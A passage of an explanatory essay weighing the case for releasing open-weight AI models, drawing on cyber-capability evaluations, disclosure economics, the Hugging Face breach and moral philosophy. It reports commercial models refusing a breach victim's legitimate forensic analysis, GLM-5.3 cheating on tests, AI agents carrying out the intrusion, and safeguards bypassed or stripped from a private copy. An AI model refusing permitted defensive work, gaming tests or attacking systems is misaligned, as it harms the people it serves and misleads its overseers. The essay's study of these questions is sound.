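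Most measures that could protect victims restrict the tool. A website can delete a model or ban its creator, and one Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the models in the study. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no models for making realistic pictures of minors. Companies that keep their image generators closed can also filter the output, but someone running an open model at home can leave the filter off.

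Image generators have many good uses, from advertising to architecture, and those may justify a release. But an architect's use of the tool does nothing for a schoolgirl humiliated by a generated image. A developer who argues that the good outweighs the bad is asking some people to bear harm for others' benefit, and can't tell those people that the tool protects them.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

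The letter of July 24, 2026 argues mainly from cybersecurity, one of the fields where defenders have the most to gain from the tool. It says that open models "broaden defensive capability", which is true if more defenders get access to them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes an Nvidia blog post which argues that defenders who can't inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own machines may be unable to respond when speed matters most. A hospital under attack, for example, may not want to send its records to an outside company, or wait for that company to decide whether a question about malware is allowed.

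Dario Amodei answered within days in a statement published by his company, Anthropic. He agreed that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was "at least as likely". He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials. He thought Operation Warp Speed, the US government's Covid vaccine program, had shown that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case.

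Amodei was answering a stronger claim than the letter's signatories had made. The word "necessarily" is his and doesn't appear in the letter, which says that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But even the signatories' weaker claim needs more support, because a release can broaden defensive capability and still leave people less safe if it helps attackers more. The letter doesn't compare the gains to defenders and attackers, and it doesn't discuss biology or intimate images.

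Amodei's alternative was to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for dangerous abilities before release, and to use the results to settle the question. Tests can show what a model does for an attacker, but they are worse at showing how quickly hospitals will install patches or how many people will use the model to defend themselves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) suggests that evaluations may be better at raising alarms than at giving assurance, and raises the question of how a developer would then know when the risks of open release are too high. Testing would still be better than assuming the answer, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer while it still controls the weights.

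### Why Alexander stopped objecting

Alexander illustrated his 2015 objection to open AI with an imaginary bomb. In the 1920s, elites worry that one country will monopolize nuclear weapons, so they invent a version that anybody can build from the parts of a Model T car. If the builder makes a mistake, the bomb destroys half the world. The elites send instructions to every household so that no country has an advantage. Everyone has equal access, but this protects nobody, and within a week everyone is dead.

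In his comparison with AI, as in the rest of his argument, he assumed that AI would improve very quickly and be hard to control. If so, defenders would have neither the time nor a safe way to use their own copies.

In August 2026, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he was now neutral. He and others had at first expected powerful AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had them to do frontier research. Computing power turned out to matter much more. People who download a model today can use it, but he thinks they can't build a better one, which makes open release less frightening than he had expected.

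He also relied on closed models' lead over open ones, which he put at about six months. He thought this would give the owners of safe closed models time to warn everyone and prepare, and he expected the balance to favor defenders even after that. Epoch AI measured a shorter lead, averaging four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also treats the lead as time to prepare, but warns that releasing a dangerous model's weights creates a lasting risk of misuse.

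Alexander did not expect defenders to win against deliberate misuse. He predicted that criminals would use open models for hacking, perhaps causing billions of dollars in damage, and that governments would then panic and ban open weights. He expected something similar with bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and AI would make them twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would come first as a warning. He thought that fighting open models before any such warning would use up political influence that safety advocates need for threats that give none. He also saw value in AI that belongs to its user, and thought its supporters deserved a chance to prove him wrong.

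Alexander acknowledged that bioterrorism might be too rare to provide the warning in time. As a rough calculation, suppose AI takes a year to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand, and that serious attempts happen at random. The chance that nobody tries during that year, and so no warning comes, is 61% if attempts average one every two years and 2% if they average four a year. He thought AI would probably make attempts more frequent, which would make a warning more likely.

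The warning might also come too late for models that were already released. A government can forbid new releases and order websites to delete old ones, but it can't delete the copies on people's computers. If the model used in the first small attack could also be used for a much larger one, a ban would do little to prevent the larger attack.

Alexander's neutrality is a judgment about which political fights are worth having, and he doesn't address blame. His forecast that disaster will prompt governments to act makes it harder for a developer who relies on it to avoid blame, because someone who releases a model for that reason expects the disaster and can't claim afterward that nobody saw it coming.

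## What published hacking tools and open models did for attackers and defenders

People who publish hacking tools can learn a good deal about how criminals use them, because security companies take malicious software apart and report what they find. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a program that checked networks for known weaknesses. Critics warned of a wave of break-ins, which did not follow. Later tools were far more powerful, and their authors have defended them with most of the arguments that AI developers use now.

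### The argument over offensive security tools

An offensive security tool is software that does something an attacker would want to do, such as getting into a network or staying there unnoticed. Its lawful users include penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Many testers rely on tools that other people wrote and gave away.

*Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) described a years-long dispute with very little evidence on either side. Supporters of publication say that free tools teach defenders what attacks look like, keep penetration testers up to date and bring newcomers into a profession that is short of trained people. Opponents, who mostly work in defense, say that publication gives adversaries free software that they would otherwise have to spend time and money writing. Defenders want attackers to have to spend a lot of both. According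 to *malware gangs love open source* (2020), opponents also complain that attackers who use popular tools can hide among legitimate tests. A company that spots such a tool on its network may assume its own testers put it there.

The two sides are counting different things. Suppose a free tool saves a month of work for each of a thousand testers and each of ten criminal groups. We can't tell whether the tool improved safety without knowing what the testers fixed and what the criminals stole in the time they saved.

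### Litvak's map of 129 tools

Paul Litvak worked at Intezer, a security company with a large database of code from malicious programs. In 2020 he collected 129 open-source offensive tools and looked for each one in security reports and malware samples. The reports alone would have missed many cases, because some tools are libraries, code that a programmer builds into a larger program, and analysts often don't mention libraries.

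Litvak wrote software that compiled dozens of the libraries in every form he could generate, since the same source code can produce different machine code. He then searched Intezer's database for the resulting patterns. A match in malware that analysts had already linked to a group was evidence that the group had used the library.

He found users at every level, from what Digidator's *Most Hackers Use OST Projects in Their Jobs* calls low-level hackers to government-backed groups. But attackers rarely adopted tools that took deep understanding to operate, even when those tools were plainly useful. In a separate count from the same year, researchers at the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers that attackers were using to control infected computers, as TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reported. Open-source and commercial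 tools dominated the most common types.

The two most popular tools in that count were Metasploit, which has a free open-source edition, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial product. Cobalt Strike's maker charges thousands of dollars and screens its customers, but criminals use pirated copies. Restricting access therefore did not keep the tool from all criminals, though it may have stopped some who couldn't get a copy.

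Litvak's map shows that criminals and spies use published tools, which some supporters of publication had played down. It can't show that publication did more harm than good, because he searched for the tools only among attackers. A similar search of testers' laptops would presumably have found the same tools. There is also no way to compare these results with a world in which nobody published the tools. Some of these groups would have written their own, others would have bought them, and a few might have given up. The map may also exaggerate how much attackers depend on public code, since a group that writes everything itself is harder to recognize.

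That last point also helps defenders, because they can detect attackers by the code they share. Litvak used the libraries to write detection rules that are harder to evade than rules based on text inside a program. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*, this helped Intezer in June 2020 find tools belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean state group, that almost no security product had detected. Litvak advised authors who publish such tools to make them harder to use, or to build in unusual values that help defenders detect the criminals who will use them.

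### Whether publishing a flaw brings on attacks

Economists have come closer to measuring cause and effect by studying software flaws instead of hacking tools. Someone who finds a flaw can publish it at once, which is called full disclosure, or tell the software's maker privately and wait. Waiting gives the maker time to write a patch but may also remove the maker's reason to hurry.

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modeled this choice in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). A simplified version of their reasoning runs as follows. Suppose that producing a patch in *t* days costs the maker *K*/*t*, because rushing is expensive, and that customers lose *L* for each day they wait. The best time for everyone together minimizes

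*K*/*t* + *Lt*, which gives *t* = √(*K*/*L*)

If the maker bears only a fraction λ of its customers' losses, it minimizes *K*/*t* + λ*Lt* and takes √(*K*/(λ*L*)) days, so a maker that bears a quarter of the losses takes twice as long as it should. The threat of publication makes delay more expensive for the maker. Arora and his coauthors concluded that a public body should use a deadline to hurry the maker, and that a longer deadline does not always produce a better patch.

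Real companies do respond to this pressure. In 2010, Arora, Telang and two colleagues found that once a flaw became public, the software's maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is good evidence for supporters of publication, who had long said that companies ignore problems nobody else knows about.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure did not change the total number of attacks, but the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The effect was stronger when people reported many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggested that attackers may deliberately strike when security staff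 are busiest. That would be especially worrying now, because AI is finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

Neither result comes from a randomized experiment. The people who find a flaw decide how to disclose it, and they may treat the most interesting flaws differently. Later work on published exploit code, meaning programs that take advantage of a particular flaw, has the same problem. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public service that estimates which flaws attackers will use, includes published exploit code among its predictors. The code's publication is therefore useful for deciding what to patch first, but it doesn't prove that the code caused the attacks, since researchers prefer to write exploits for flaws that attackers also find attractive.

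Published exploits used to be scarce. Allen Householder and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found in 2020 that only about 4% of cataloged flaws had public exploit code within a year. Attackers could write their own for the rest, but that took skill and time. This scarcity offers much less protection when an open model can write exploits on request. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's Firefox experiments, in which GLM-5.3 needed only about $1,000 of computing.

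Publishing a single flaw puts pressure on one company, which can usually fix it, while publishing a model that finds flaws in any software puts pressure on every software maker at once, including volunteers who never agreed to a deadline.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test to estimate that open models lag four to seven months behind the frontier at cyber tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

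In the first test, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks and five attempts at each. A data analyst with no security training could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest needed at least ten years of experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a closed model from five months before.

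The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The test networks also have no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model could do well on them and still fail against a company that monitors its network.

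CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and well below those of the strongest closed American models. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) described GLM-5.2 as rivaling Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at about half the cost, but this referred to its abilities as an agent in general. CAISI found both closed models ahead on cyber tasks.

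The open models were much cheaper. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. With $10,000, a user could make about 117 attempts with either version of Opus, 217 with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with V4-Pro. But extra attempts help little if the model always gets stuck in the same place. V4-Pro got less far than a closed model that had not been among the best even when it was new. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stopped making progress with most of the attack left to complete.

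AISI measured only attacks, so these figures don't show whether extra computing helps attackers more than people who investigate attacks. Testing this would require giving one model increasing amounts of computing for both kinds of work and comparing how much it improves at each. Investigators could plausibly run out of useful work sooner, because an investigation is finished once every recorded event is explained, while an attacker can always try another target. But investigations can also be very large, as one company learned that same month.

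### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 the model-sharing website Hugging Face discovered that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and taken several credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of AI agents carried out the whole intrusion over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Staff fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials, and found no tampering with the public models.

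The staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, many of them decoys, to work out what the agents had done. They first tried leading commercial models, which meant sending large amounts of real attack code to the companies that ran them. The models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face said had "refused a large part of that work".

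The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, and it helped them finish in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. They also didn't have to send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials to an outside provider, which would have mattered even if the commercial models had accepted the requests.

The attack came from closed models. Hugging Face did not know this when it published its account, but OpenAI later said that a combination of its own models had driven the intrusion, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released. OpenAI had failed to control its models even though it keeps their weights private, and Hugging Face recovered with the help of a model that anyone can download.

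The incident is a strong example in favor of open weights, and the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, used it to argue that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety nonprofit SaferAI, called that overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos has a point, because GLM-5.2 did not stop the attack. A separate monitoring system caught it, and GLM-5.2 helped explain it afterward.

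In its own account, Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could reduce the problem by verifying defenders in advance, and they already do something similar for their most capable models. But a victim using a hosted model would still have to send its data to the provider.

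Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it employs AI specialists and owns the hardware to run a very large model at short notice. A reader commenting on the company's post asked whether a smaller organization could manage with a much smaller model or was out of luck. Another replied that four small AI computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2. Even if that is right, the smaller organization needs someone to buy them, set them up and know what to look for, which is hard to arrange during an attack.

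### The dispute over GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners access. This was a brief defender-first release, meaning that chosen defenders got the capability before the public did.

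Z.ai presented the model as a challenge to Anthropic, which had announced its own hacking-capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April and restricted it to selected organizations. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. A restricted program is most likely to leave these groups out. Z.ai also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Critics replied that such measures are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

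On September 29, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, but accepted that defenders could also benefit.

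*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post by someone who usually recommends running models at home, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be chance. In a harder test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. Two older models, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored zero, which Anthropic took as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. So few successes are weak evidence of a threshold, but they fit the results of the larger test.

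The figures for bypassing safeguards matter mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a company that hosts it with the safeguards on. Vonk estimates that someone with a private copy can remove the safeguards altogether for about $1,200. Much stronger refusals would therefore have improved Z.ai's score but given the public little more protection from a determined criminal.

Anthropic sells models that compete with Z.ai's, so readers had reason to be wary. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn, who had made a similar argument before Anthropic did, acknowledged the financial motive and still thought the company was right. Outside testers largely agreed about GLM-5.3's ability. CAISI's assessment, published twelve days before Anthropic's, ranked it as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. The security firm Irregular found that the model could complete attacks with several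 stages, though it broke its instructions in separate tests, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A model that cheats can look more capable than it is, so testers have to check how it reached an answer.

People disagree more seriously about what happened next. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in early October that little had changed in the month after the weights came out. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more attacks by speeding up an existing trend, not by creating a new kind of danger. He wrote that people who had predicted a disaster had made a claim that events could prove wrong.

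Later that month, so many critical flaws came to light in widely used software that people called it "Black October", and emergency responders were reportedly under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier view but said he was nervous about it, and gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. In the Firefox case, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a particular website.

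Black October doesn't settle the dispute, because a jump in the number of known flaws could mean that attackers were getting better or that defenders were finally finding problems that had been there for years. Lambert doesn't trace the flaws to GLM-5.3 or any other open model, and closed models were also finding many flaws. Working out what the release added would require knowing which models the attackers used, and they have good reason to hide that.

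### Who gained, how soon and with how much skill

In this episode, the defenders Anthropic had chosen benefited first. In the months before GLM-5.3 arrived, members of its restricted program used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This large benefit came from unequal access, but much of the public shared in it without having the model, by installing the repairs. However, jyn thought the hard part would be getting those repairs onto people's machines.

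The head start lasted less than five months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a slightly longer delay, based on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests. Either way, a company that replaces its systems every few years cannot do so before an equivalent open model appears. Z.ai gave defenders a head start of two weeks, which may be enough to fix a browser but not a hospital network.

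Once a model's weights are public, attackers and defenders can start using it on the same day, but attackers have less work left to do. Joshua Saxe, who until recently led technical work on AI security at Meta, nevertheless thinks AI has favored defenders so far, mainly because they have used it to fix bugs in bulk. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, he also said he expected governments to turn open models such as GLM into very powerful weapons by training them further.

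Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, called for less attention to keeping frontier models away from attackers, who already had a capable one. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a warning about AI and cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could reserve these capabilities for well-meaning users.

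The evidence that AI makes attacks easier is strongest for people who already have some skill. Litvak found that attackers of every kind used published tools but seldom the difficult ones, so easier tools should help more people attack. AI makes many tools easier to use. Vonk describes a day-long session in which GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack, with less than an hour of attention from one of Anthropic's researchers. But that researcher was a professional who knew which target to choose and could tell whether the result was real, so the session is better evidence of how much time the model can save an expert than of what a beginner could do alone.

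Defenders also benefited unevenly. Large software makers, members of restricted programs, and companies like Hugging Face that could run an open model themselves benefited most clearly. Small teams gained a tool they could not otherwise have had, if someone on the team knew how to use it. Organizations without such a person benefited only from fixes made by others, and until they installed those fixes, they faced better-equipped attackers than before.

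## Whether it matters that others would have had the capability anyway

Saxe thought that attackers already had a capable model, and Gobronidze thought that stalkers could manage without PimEyes. If everyone who wants to do harm has such a substitute, a developer can argue that its release changed nothing, and so that it did nothing wrong. The facts often support part of the claim that the release changed nothing, but the developer still needs a separate argument that it did nothing wrong.

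### What a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to assess it for each kind of misuse. An analyst identifies the threat and the people likely to carry it out, then works out how much of this harm already happens and what already protects people from it. The analyst next estimates how much harm open models add and how easily new defenses could counter it, and finally states the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies the researchers checked left out some of these steps, so those six could not show on their own that open models made people less safe.

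Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had free tools for this and defenders could use AI too. But they judged it considerable for sexual pictures of real people made without consent. People had made such pictures with Photoshop for years, and one earlier Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000, but open image models were much easier for a beginner to use and could be adjusted to depict a particular person. An older tool for the same purpose isn't an adequate substitute if most of the people who would do harm won't learn to use it.

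The result for software flaws is out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for flaws, and assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. GLM-5.3 can now build complete exploits for anyone able to run it. The method still works, but analysts have to reapply it to each generation of models.

The answer also depends on what the release is compared with. A new open model may add a lot compared with a web search but very little compared with last month's open model. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten developers publish in turn, and each release raises the yearly damage from some crime by 5% from its previous level. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added little, but together the ten releases raise the damage by 63%.

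The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave an example of this kind in his 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", which the journal Etyka later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has hurt no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when a hundred acts together do noticeable harm, each person who commits one has done a hundredth of that harm.

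Even a correct estimate of marginal risk doesn't settle whether a developer should release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no way to weigh the added harm against the benefits, and that it doesn't count what people lose when a developer withholds a model.

### The job that somebody else would take

Glover's main subject was the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will". He imagined a scientist who thinks his country should not develop chemical and biological weapons but takes a job developing them because another scientist would take it if he refused. If that is a good defense, it also works for a hired killer or a police torturer, since other people would apply for those jobs too. Most people wouldn't accept the excuse from a torturer, but Glover, who judged acts by their consequences, thought it was surprisingly hard to say what was wrong with it.

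Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help much, for a reason Glover credits to the philosopher David Lyons. A full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that someone equally qualified would take the job if he didn't. If every scientist in that position took the job, the result would be the same as if this one did.

Glover thought it more promising to look at the consequences that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who refuses to do weapons research can do something useful instead, and his refusal may make such research slightly less respectable. He can also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called them spirals. When people sell a falling currency, for example, each sale gives others another reason to sell.

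AI developers' decisions have similar side effects. A developer can more credibly ask for rules that would bind its rivals if it withholds a dangerous model, and publishing the model gives the next developer a precedent to cite. The excuse that others would publish anyway can also make itself true. Two developers might each publish only because they expect the other to, though neither wants that result. A rival's earlier plan to publish is therefore much better evidence that the capability would have been released anyway than a general feeling that release is inevitable.

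Side effects won't always defeat the excuse. Glover admitted that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might be right to take the post.

Bernard Williams described a nearly identical case two years earlier in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and his wife's job puts a strain on the family. An older chemist can get him a position researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he turns the job down, it will go to someone who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. On a utilitarian view, George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly.

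Williams thought many people would doubt that this was the right answer, or at least that it was obviously right. He argued that utilitarianism has no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Knowing how much weapons research is done in the world isn't enough for George to decide whether he should do it himself.

Glover named this attitude after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not with his help. Glover objected that people who refuse to take part in wrongdoing often leave someone else worse off by refusing. He also suspected that we admire their character and then wrongly conclude that they acted rightly.

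Someone who agrees with Williams would say that the complaint is about what this developer did, so it isn't answered by pointing out that someone else would have released the capability. Someone who agrees with Glover would consider that relevant, but the developer would still have to count every other effect of the release.

The excuse is also weaker for a developer than for George. There is only one job, so by taking it George keeps out the enthusiast. A developer that publishes a model doesn't stop a rival from publishing its own, and criminals can then choose between the two. The developer could claim to have displaced something worse only if its model drew people away from a more dangerous one, but a criminal who can strip out safeguards has little reason to prefer the safer model.

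### Harm that either of two acts would have caused

Suppose two campers, who don't know each other, leave fires burning on opposite sides of a wood. The fires meet and destroy a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Each camper can truthfully say that the house would have burned down anyway. If that were enough to clear them, nobody would be responsible for the loss of the house, even though two people carelessly burned it down.

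Courts have faced this question. In 1920 the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld a verdict against a railway whose fire might have merged with others before reaching a man's property. The railway could be liable if its fire played a substantial part in the damage, even if another fire would have done the same damage.

No single camper changed the outcome, but each did wrong by leaving a fire burning near someone's house. The fact that the house would have burned anyway matters for other purposes. For example, it means that stopping one camper would not have saved the house.

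Two developers that publish equivalent models on the same day are in much the same position as the campers. But usually the other release is only a prediction. If a developer publishes in March and its rival would have published in June, criminals who use the model in April are using the first developer's release, and their victims might otherwise have had three more months to prepare. If the rival has already published and a criminal uses the rival's model, the developer that published second contributed nothing to that crime, though it may still have been reckless, like a camper whose fire happened to go out.

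Substitutes can therefore help justify a release, because modest benefits may outweigh a small added harm. But a release with no real benefits isn't right just because someone else would have done the same damage. Delaying access to the capability can also matter a great deal, depending on who has to wait.

### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, by Daniel Commey, presents a model of this from July 2026. Different groups look for substitutes at different speeds, so withholding a capability delays some of them much more than others. Commey assumes that a group has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute at any moment, at an average rate of λ per year. The probability that it still has none after *t* years is then e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. If the capability is worth *q* to the group, an immediate release adds, on average,

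*q* × e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>

to what the group would otherwise have at that time. The table uses *q* = 1 and the model's baseline rates for sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organized criminals, and for defenders.

| Group | λ | Average wait for a substitute | Added by release, after 1 year | Added by release, after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 | 0.06 |
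| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Opportunists with no other route | about 0 | very long | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

On these figures, withholding the model holds back defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. An intelligence agency may be able to steal a model or secretly buy access to one, while a hospital has to wait for a supplier to offer one. This is a good argument for release, and it doesn't depend on the claim that release changes nothing.

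The claim that others would have had the capability anyway fails for opportunists, who would misuse it if it were easy to get but wouldn't go looking for it. An example is a student who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate. Almost all of the value such people get from the capability comes from its release, however quickly states and criminal gangs find substitutes. Even sophisticated adversaries would have to find substitutes at a rate of about 3 a year, an average wait of four months, for release to add as little as 0.05 to their probability of having the capability after a year.

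Whether people end up safer depends on what each group does with its gain. Suppose that a unit of capability lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets sophisticated adversaries cause. The defenders' gain then exceeds the sophisticated adversaries' gain by 0.11. If opportunists do more than about 11% as much harm per unit of capability as sophisticated adversaries, that advantage disappears, even before counting irreversible losses.

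Commey gives examples in which the order of the first two groups changes. If defenders find substitutes quickly (λ = 1.5) and adversaries slowly (λ = 0.2), release adds 0.82 to the adversaries after a year and 0.22 to the defenders. The order can also change when adversaries find substitutes faster. If their rate is 2 and the defenders' is 0.5, but the capability is five times as useful for attack, release adds 0.68 to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders.

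A substitute must also be one that the group can use. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and it recommends running the model on at least 64 specialized chips. A state can treat those weights as a substitute for a closed American model, but a small clinic that must keep its records on its own computers can't. A developer who says that everyone could have got the capability elsewhere has to check that claim for each group and each task.

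The claim that others would have had the capability anyway is strongest when applied to a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding another model doesn't weaken that state, but it may leave the people the state attacks with worse tools. A developer could still have good reasons to withhold its model, but only because of the harm that other people would do with it.

Commey also compares four release policies. A developer can control access through its own service, give selected defenders the model before publishing it, publish at once with built-in safeguards, or publish with minimal restrictions. People with enough skill can remove built-in safeguards, but the safeguards may still deter casual misusers. Safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate work.

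Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions about the speed of substitution, the amount of misuse, the benefits of access and other factors. Each policy came out best in some of them:

| Policy | Share of the 2,048 settings in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then public release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
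| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges of the assumptions to illustrate competing effects, not from data, so these percentages, including the 43.6% for open weights with safeguards, are not the probabilities that each option is the right choice. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of settings with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. The assumed amount of opportunistic misuse also affected the result. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of settings in the quarter with the least misuse and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

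The argument that attackers would have had the capability anyway depends on how long attackers and defenders take to start using it, which nobody has measured. The AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones compares only release dates. It doesn't show how long a criminal gang or a water company takes to get such a model and put it to work. A developer who makes the argument usually has little evidence about these delays.

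### One mistaken developer is enough

When there are enough developers, somebody else would often have released the model anyway. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why this is poor evidence that the release was a good idea.

Suppose that ten developers could each publish a certain model, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that all ten care only about the public interest. Each judges the matter independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly favoring release. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

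1 − (1 − 0.1)<sup>10</sup> = 65%

With twenty developers, the chance that at least one judges wrongly would be 88%. Nobody in the example is greedy or unusually optimistic, and 90% of the individual judgments are right, but the developer with the most favorable view decides for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Australia's rabbits. By the middle of the nineteenth century, many people could have brought wild rabbits to the country, but it still had hardly any. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England for hunting and a touch of home. Rabbits went on to ruin huge areas of farmland. Austin could have said that somebody else would eventually have brought them, and he might well have been right.

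The 65% figure depends on the developers making mistakes independently. If they read the same research and share the same enthusiasms, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the figure could fall to as little as 10%. Real developers also have commercial reasons to publish or withhold, which the example leaves out.

There is also no common standard to stop the most optimistic developer from releasing a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can freely publish, after very little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

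A developer about to be the first to publish a capability should ask why others who have it haven't published it. They may know something the developer doesn't, or the developer may be making a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much more cautious people should be when others can also act, using a simple case where estimates of an action's value are typically off by one unit. A person who alone can act should do so if their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1.

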